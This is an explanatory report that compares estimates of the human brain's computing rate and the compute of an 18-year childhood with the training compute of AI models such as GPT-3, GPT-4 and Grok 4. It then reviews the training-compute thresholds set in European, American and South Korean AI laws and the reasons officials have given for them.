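One version compares the brain with a V100 chip. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory, 10 times the brain's short-distance rate, and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips, 300 times the brain's long-distance rate. Without other evidence, one might guess that the V100 is also at least as fast as the brain at arithmetic, which would put the brain's rate at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

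Comparing memory instead of communication gives a very different answer. At one byte per synapse, the brain has as much memory as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together can perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Neither memory nor communication is a better basis for the comparison.

The other version comes from AI Impacts and uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can search a large random network by following its connections. AI Impacts counts each signal crossing a synapse as one traversal, which gives an estimate of about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its rate would be 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

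This calculation is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because both start from the number of synaptic signals. It assigns 500 to 600 FLOP to each signal, while the mechanistic method assigns 1 to 100. This higher ratio comes from the design of supercomputers, not from evidence about synapses, and it has changed as chip designs have changed.

A random network is also a poor model of the brain's wiring. Byrnes imagined dividing a brain among 400 chips, each simulating a cube about 13.5 millimetres across. Most connections are short enough to stay within one cube, and he estimated that traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of AI Impacts' figure. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. Carlsmith did not check the communication estimates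 closely and gives them little weight.

### Childhood compute by method

The next table multiplies the main brain rates by 18 years, using the adult rate throughout. It includes a high estimate from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, in which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They treat that figure as a loose guide to what an AI would need, and give only an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of it.

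| Method | What the rate describes | Brain rate (FLOP/s) | Childhood compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate | Efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Counting synapses and signals | A model of neurons and synapses detailed enough to match the brain's performance | 10^13 to 10^17, centre 10^15 | 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25, centre 6 × 10^23 |
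| Merkle's energy estimate | Jumps of nerve impulses along fibres, at one synapse per jump | 2 × 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | A classifier enlarged to human level, then scaled up to the whole brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | A chip that moves data at least as fast as the brain | up to 10^14 | up to 6 × 10^22 |
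| Communication, compared with supercomputers | A machine that follows connections as fast as the brain | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Deep networks fitted to the retina | Networks that reproduce the spikes of particular cells | 10^16 to 10^20 | 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^28 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | The brain's own computation | 10^20 to 10^21 | 6 × 10^28 to 6 × 10^29 |
| Physical ceiling | The most 8-bit arithmetic that 20 watts could support if every operation erases 8 bits | 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 |

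Averaging these figures would be wrong because the rows of the table describe different things, and several of them can be right at once. Well-written programs might need only 6 × 10^22 FLOP to do a childhood's work, a neuron-by-neuron model might need 6 × 10^23, and 20 watts might be unable to support more than 6 × 10^29.

Including the physical ceiling distorts an average the most. The ordinary average of Moravec's figure, the mechanistic centre and the physical ceiling is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a third of the ceiling. Averaging the exponents instead gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 50 times the mechanistic centre.

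That result would also change with the choice of ceiling. Carlsmith mentions a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Including Lloyd's limit with the three figures and averaging the exponents again would raise the result to about 10^34 FLOP, although the limit contains no information about brains. It is more sensible to use the lowest ceiling that seems reliable than to average them.

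Agreement between rows can be misleading too. The mechanistic estimate, the supercomputer comparison and the retina estimate scaled up by synapse count all depend on the number of synapses. If that number is too high, all three will be too high.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith weighed the evidence and gave his own judgement rather than an average. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and over 18 years that rate comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. He sees less than a 10% chance that 10^21 FLOP/s is too little, and that rate comes to 6 × 10^29 FLOP over the same period.

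In an appendix, he considers only models with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. He gives more detailed probabilities there for the lowest rate at which such a model could match the brain's performance.

| Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Over 18 years (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | Below 6 × 10^21 | about 15% |
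| 10^13 to 10^15 | 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^25 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^29 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | Above 6 × 10^29 | about 5% |

The lowest range is right only if the brain sends fewer signals than most estimates assume, or if one FLOP is enough for several signals. The 20% range could be right if something important changes at every synapse more than a thousand times a second, perhaps as part of learning. The last 5% partly covers the possibility that the experts and arguments Carlsmith relied on are wrong in some way he has not noticed.

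Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. This overall judgement is higher than the 45% total of the first two rows because it allows any program, including one that doesn't model individual neurons. By one estimate, about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, and Carlsmith says he would investigate this first if he had more time.

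He is less convinced by the argument that much of the brain is unnecessary. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet some of the few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments. But it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, and it may be essential for skills such as surgery or calligraphy. Leaving it out would probably reduce the brain rate by less than a factor of ten.

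Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and his probabilities were still shifting in the last stages of the project. He consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to find a representative sample. He suspects that those who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole, which may have skewed his probabilities in that direction.

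## Whether a childhood is like a training run

A childhood of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP is a useful benchmark for AI only if growing up and training a model are the same sort of process. In both, experience gradually changes a very large number of connection strengths, and the system becomes much more capable. But evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, a child hears far fewer words than a language model reads, and a brain uses compute at about the same rate whether a person is growing up or doing a job. Any of these differences could make comparing the two totals misleading.

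### The lifetime anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, using 2020 algorithms. One of its six hypotheses, the lifetime anchor, assumes that engineers' algorithms learn about as efficiently as people do, so it starts from the 10^24 FLOP Cotra calculated for a 30-year childhood.

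Even if a human lifetime is the right comparison, Cotra expected training to take more compute than a lifetime does. Her median was 10^27 FLOP, about 1,000 times higher, though she admitted that the factor was somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason was that AI models had trained on far more data than a person takes in. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played *StarCraft II* for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She also noted that a larger model needs more data as well as more compute per second, so a model ten times larger than expected would take about 100 times as much compute to train. Engineers might need more compute still to teach a model things babies seem to know at birth, such as what a face looks like. Finally, she thought training resembled manufacturing,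 and human artefacts tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes objects to this last argument. Carlsmith's brain rate is the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to do a brain's work, so it already includes the inefficiency of using chips. If chips supplying 10^15 FLOP/s draw 200 kilowatts, they already use 10,000 times as much power as a brain, and the general inefficiency of human artefacts compared with natural ones is no reason to multiply by another 1,000. Byrnes is right that multiplying again counts the same inefficiency twice, but his objection does not affect the argument about data.

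He expects the right factor to be well below one, once people understand how the brain learns. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only pass a wave of activity around in a loop. A programmer could replace one with a single line of code that computes a sine wave, but nobody can yet do the same for the circuits that learn.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She thought it could be right only if a model far smaller than a brain were enough, or if a brain-sized model could learn from much less data than any known network needed, and she considered both unlikely. She also argued that if a transformative model needed only a few orders of magnitude more compute than AlphaStar, whose 10^23 FLOP of training cost about $1 million, some company would probably have paid for one already. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of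 those between 10^23 and 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

Byrnes replies that no company can buy a training run for an algorithm that nobody has invented. This is a good defence of his hypothesis, but Cotra was considering a different one. She asked what the algorithms of 2020 could do. Byrnes assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's networks, though he says he does not fully believe this, and asks how much compute training would need once researchers find that algorithm. Both could be right, because 2020's algorithms could need far more compute than a childhood while some future algorithm needs less.

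### The rival anchors

Cotra put most of her weight on hypotheses that require much more compute than a lifetime.

| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Compute from birth to adulthood | median about 10^27, after adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's rate of computation | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's rate of computation | between the short and long horizons | 30% |
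| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's rate of computation | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's rate and the size of the genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Compute of all nervous systems since the earliest animals | about 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | more than evolution | 10% |

The neural-network hypotheses start from a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's brain rate, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She then calculates

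training compute = model's rate × horizon length × number of horizons.

The horizon is how long a model has to act before it is clear whether it did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for a research project. The number of horizons needed for training grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Lengthening the horizon from seconds to years multiplies the total training compute by around 10^7, which is why these three hypotheses span such a wide range.

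For the genome hypothesis, Cotra kept the long horizons but cut the parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte in the human genome. The table's figure of 10^33 is based on one five-year trial per parameter. She doubted that researchers could design such a compact model, and pointed out that a mouse's genome is as large as a human's. By the same reasoning, a model that learned new skills as well as a mouse would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and no one had made one.

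The evolution figure is the total computation of 10^21 animals, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP/s), over 10^16 seconds. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects other estimates. One critic thought that rerunning evolution would require simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, at 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil converted all the sunlight the Earth has received into computation at Landauer's limit and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt redid his calculation with the efficiency of a human body and got 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

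The failure of Cotra's forecast, which put human-level AI in the 2050s, is not much evidence for or against the lifetime anchor. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the forecast's lateness mainly to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. He also found that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the date. (The retrospective gives Cotra's evolution figure as 10^45, but it was 10^41.)

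### What a newborn inherits

If evolution counts as training, childhood is a short final stage of it. On Cotra's estimate, evolution used almost 2 × 10^17 times as much compute as one childhood. Adding even a trillionth of evolution's compute to that of one childhood would bring the total for a human mind to about 175,000 childhoods' worth.

But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is 750 megabytes. The brain has 10^14 synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes cannot set the strength of each one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times the size of the genome. A newborn therefore cannot inherit anything like a trained model's parameters. Genes can specify cell types, rough wiring between regions, rules for changing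 synapses and some instincts.

The genome's size limits how much information evolution passed on, but does not show how much compute evolution used to find it. A learning rule that fits on one page could still have taken an enormous search to find. The size of the search also does not show how good the result is. Cotra calculated that AlphaStar's training used less compute than evolution does in a second. If compute were all that mattered, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Evolution was also wasteful, because the number of animals alive at a time depended on how many their habitats could support, and survival often depended on luck.

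In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he thinks most of what matters is learned, and rejects the view that evolution filled the brain with intricate machinery that engineers will struggle to match. He accepts that the brain's architecture and settings are finely tuned, but thinks a small team of programmers could find equivalents by trial and error. He also guesses that fewer than half of the synapses in the cortex are innate scaffolding, leaving the rest to store what a person learns. These are judgements, not measurements. Cotra gives examples of what babies may be born with, including a feel for physics and for the structure of language. Such abilities could save a child a lot of learning without taking up much of the genome.

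The usual count of training compute covers only one run. It leaves out the failed experiments and earlier models that led engineers to the design, and the lives of the people who wrote the training text. Leaving evolution out of the childhood figure is consistent with this, because both counts start from a finished design. But the designs may differ greatly in quality, and a childhood's compute is enough only for a learner that starts with a newborn's design.

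### What a child learns from

Children are exposed to far fewer words than language models. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts a child's early exposure at 10^7 to 10^8 words, compared with 10^12 to 10^13 for many current large language models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. By college age, a person has encountered about 350 million words on average, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). Many current models are therefore trained on roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times as many words as a college-age person has encountered.

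A large amount of text does not guarantee good grammar either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) followed a small model, Pythia-160m, through training on 3 × 10^11 tokens, more than 2,000 times the 100 million words a child has encountered by age 13. By the end, the model scored 74% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, and a larger version scored about 80%.

A child's brain does much more computation per word than GPT-3 did per token in training. A childhood of 6 × 10^23 FLOP spread over 350 million words comes to about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP per word, while GPT-3's training took about 10^12 FLOP per token. Most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with language, so the per-word figure doesn't measure how much computation the brain uses to process a word.

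Children also take in a great deal besides words. Moravec's figures for the retina, a million nerve fibres and ten images a second, give 10^7 values per second from one eye. Over the 3.3 × 10^8 waking seconds of childhood, one eye supplies about 3 × 10^15 values, around 50 times the roughly 6 × 10^13 characters in a text of 10^13 words.

This comparison probably overstates how much information the child receives, because most of what an eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, while text is dense with information. Even if an adult brain stores 100 gigabytes, which is Byrnes's revised upper limit, it keeps only about one bit for every 4,000 values one eye sent during childhood. Raw counts therefore cannot show which learner has the richer data. Children also have advantages that no count includes. They can point at a dog and ask what it is, and adults fit their answers to what the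 child already knows.

Frank compared how vocabulary grows with exposure in children and in models. He found that children pick up words faster as they go, while models do not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. The kind of language children hear therefore does not seem to explain the whole gap in data. Frank suggests that children get better at using what they hear, which might explain part of it. But a model trained on speech alone lacks what a child can see and touch, so the result does not show whether children's advantage comes from better learning or from richer senses.

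*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. One would expect this if much of the meaning came from the sights that accompanied the words. The words the models predicted best also tended to be the ones children learned, so the transcripts preserve some of what a child gets from speech.

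Byrnes expects a model to make up the difference without a body, by learning from videos, books and virtual worlds and then practicing a little in the real world. Whether or not he is right, nobody has trained a model to an adult's general ability on as few words as a child encounters, so a childhood's FLOP would not be enough for any current method.

### Compute for learning and compute for working

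Byrnes also compares the compute of training with the compute of using the result. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work, because it lasts 20 years. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about Cotra's forecast, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. The ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude.

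Karnofsky's figure is for a future AI, and Byrnes believes it is an extrapolation from language models. Cotra's assumptions lead to similar numbers. A model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Her short-horizon estimate for training it is 10^31 FLOP, which is 30 million times as much.

The ratio for existing language models is smaller. Reading GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens at human speed would take about 3,200 years, and processing a token takes two to three times as much compute in training as in use. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 6,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as having it read for a year at human speed, which is 300 to 500 times the brain's ratio of 20. A model trained on 10^13 words would have a ratio around 10,000 times the brain's. For existing models, the difference from the brain is therefore closer to three or four orders of magnitude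 than seven.

One possible explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that people don't live long enough. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide compute between a language model's size and its training data, a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years. No animal lives that long, so evolution produced a large network that learns briefly. Byrnes thinks this is partly right, but he doubts that the brain's memory is large enough for the argument to work. He also points out that people's skills tend to level off, which is hard to explain if their brains have had only a tiny fraction of the ideal training.

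The brain's size may also make up for a lack of data. A commenter told Byrnes that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models but have far more connections than they need to store it, and that this helps them learn from fewer examples. Byrnes later suggested that this might work because a network with spare capacity can keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas about the world until enough evidence supports one. Such a network takes a lot of compute to run but needs less experience, which would make the ratio of training to use small.

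If all of evolution's 10^41 FLOP counted as training, the brain's ratio of training compute to the compute of one year's work would rise to about 3 × 10^18, ten orders of magnitude above Karnofsky's ratio. Byrnes says only that different algorithms are different.

Brains and language models use compute very differently. GPT-3 took about half a childhood's compute to train, but when reading at human speed it runs at only about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate for the brain. Its training ran a much smaller network than the brain through text that would take a person thousands of years to read.

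### AI models measured in childhoods

The table below gives the training compute of several models and its ratio to the compute of an 18-year childhood. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Those for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 are based on the standard approximation of six FLOP per active parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The further training that produced R1 brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a calculation by the *New York Times*, reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

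| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Childhoods at 10^15 FLOP/s | Childhoods at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 37 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 880 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10^27 | almost 1,750 | almost 18 |

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which a brain at the central rate would perform in five hours.

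The estimates for AI models are uncertain, but much less so than the brain rate. When developers publish too little to calculate the compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. In checks against models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. One of the larger errors was for an earlier DeepSeek model, whose training compute was estimated from its scores at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP but was actually only 10^24.

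GPT-3, trained with about half a childhood's compute, could write fluent paragraphs and imitate a task from a few examples, but it often contradicted itself and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. GPT-4, trained with 37 childhoods' compute, could pass a simulated bar exam and write short programs, but it could not reliably carry out a long project. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, yet it solved most of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, which GPT-4 could not do.

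Current models can work for much longer. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Not all recent models need record amounts of compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, or about 175 childhoods, and many used considerably less. Kaplan (2026) gave these FLOP amounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as quoted by the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. They include the reinforcement learning that follows the main training on text. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting Kaplan's statement.

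At the central brain rate, these figures suggest that AI algorithms used to learn much less efficiently than brains and have since improved. OpenAI used 37 childhoods' worth of compute to train GPT-4, which could recall more facts than any person but could not do most adults' jobs. Two years later, DeepSeek got better results in mathematics with 7 childhoods' worth. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with at most 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a year earlier, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

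The comparison between models and brains depends heavily on how many FLOP/s the brain is assumed to perform, but the comparison between models does not. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4 was trained with less than half the compute of a childhood, so its weaknesses would not show that its algorithm was less efficient than the brain's. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, even GPT-3 was trained with more than 50 times the compute of a childhood, and its algorithm would look very inefficient.

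GPT-4 is also evidence against the simplest version of the lifetime anchor. Its training used about 20 times Cotra's starting point of 10^24 FLOP, with algorithms somewhat better than those of 2020, and it did not transform the world economy. Her adjusted figure of 10^27 FLOP is harder to test, because GPT-6 Astra's training came close to it but used far better algorithms than the 2020 ones her estimate assumed. If a model trained with that much compute does not prove transformative, her adjusted figure was probably too low as well, but even if it does, the algorithms of 2020 might have needed much more compute.

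None of these comparisons can establish the least compute that would produce a human-level AI. A successful training run shows that its compute was enough for whatever the model can do. A disappointing run shows only that a particular algorithm and dataset fell short. In either case, a better method might need less compute. Likewise, even if a person grows up on 6 × 10^23 FLOP, another kind of learner might need only half as much. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement over time, and thought it might eventually fall below 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of a childhood's compute.

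## The thresholds in law and where their numbers came from

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and South Korea have set training-compute thresholds between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Where officials have explained these figures, they have cited the AI models of the time and their capabilities, not the human brain.

A law can use a compute threshold to select the developers of the largest models for closer scrutiny, to presume that models above it are dangerous, or to forbid something. The table lists the main thresholds and the purpose of each.

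| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Presume danger |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Treatment as a general-purpose model | In use, not binding | Select |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 | Select |
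| US Treasury investment rule | 10^25, or 10^24 for biological sequences | Ban on certain investments in Chinese AI | In effect since January 2025 | Forbid |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10^23 | Notice of certain other investments | In effect since January 2025 | Select |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | Safety testing | Vetoed in September 2024 | Select |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 | Select |
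| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Select |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Risk management | In force since January 2026 | Select |

### The European Union's two figures

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the examples of making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and of losing control over autonomous models.

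A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties, but not from these.

Developers can contest the presumption with evidence that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the European Commission accepts the evidence, the extra duties end. Pointing to safeguards generally does not help, because a model with well-controlled risks still has those risks, as the Commission explains in its answers to developers. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the number of parameters,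 the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, legislators adopted an amendment in May 2026 that postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. The amended version of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

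The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

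The Commission's lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines published in July 2025. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as a general-purpose model if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow that a model above the threshold may not count if it can do only one narrow task, and that a versatile model below it may count.

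The guidelines also make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

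Which compute to include in the total is partly a matter of choice. The EU counts the main training run, later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data that aren't publicly accessible. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the main run's compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Measuring the total again after every modification would be a lot of work for such a small correction. Their argument is weaker now that some developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run.

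### American federal law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order did not require these tests, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting requirement would push companies to run them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

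For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order's threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised biology models generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so few would have reached 10^26. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for biology models. Researchers know less about how these models improve with compute, and data quality matters more.

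The order also required reports on large groups of connected chips, with the threshold set as a rate, 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. People sometimes confuse the two kinds of threshold. SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, a 2024 news report, wrongly describes the 10^26 threshold, which is a total, as operations "per second". Reaching that rate would take about 320 billion A100 chips.

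One federal rule with a compute threshold remains in effect. It is the Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI and other technologies relevant to national security (described by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*). The rule bans certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain other transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

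Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed another federal threshold in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme before releasing it.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train, and it required their developers to test them for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

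A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but no minimum training cost. Developers of models above 10^26 have safety and transparency duties. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a risk management plan and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Anthropic, which supported the bill, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point". The California Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to assess whether the definition is still suitable.

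New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally combined three tests. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and also models made from those by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can produce a capable model with a small fraction of the original's compute, so a compute threshold alone would miss it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, SB 53. That law also uses 10^26 FLOP, so matching it did not require changing the compute figure. A bill proposed in Arizona includes all three of New York's original tests.

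South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a training compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to be ready to respond to safety incidents. The act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. An early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler.

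### What 10^25 was meant to capture

The European threshold was a late addition. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations.

The Commission explains in its questions and answers that 10^25 is meant to capture the most advanced models, those at least as capable as any before them. It gave the same explanation when it briefed journalists on the political agreement in December 2023. According to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, TechCrunch's report of the briefing, officials described 10^25 as an initial threshold aimed at the current generation of leading models, but said that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to particular models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini.

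The figure does fit the stated aim. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when the negotiators settled on the figure, took about twice that much compute. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported to exceed the threshold, Inflection-2, and a few more that exceeded it according to outside estimates, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A threshold ten times higher would have missed all of them.

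The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which states the Act's reasons, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It also calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding tests of what models can do. It does not explain why the initial figure should be 10^25 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote another reason from the Commission, that the abilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". This is a reason to examine such models, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous.

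The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, has a clearer origin. The European Commission says this is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The AI Act already treats a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the guidelines convert that size into compute. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22. That would be enough for only 1.7 trillion tokens, so the tenfold increase corresponds to assuming ten times as much training data.

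### What 10^26 was meant to leave out

The American threshold was aimed at models that did not exist yet. When Biden signed the order, GPT-4's training compute was estimated at about a fifth of 10^26, and as of July 2024 no model had been officially reported to have reached the threshold. The order gave no reason for the number, but instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly.

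Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, explained the threshold more fully when investors attacked the bill. In a letter that SecurityWeek quotes, he called 10^26 a clear way to exclude many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He wrote that developers had tested existing models for highly hazardous abilities and that the bill would not cover those models.

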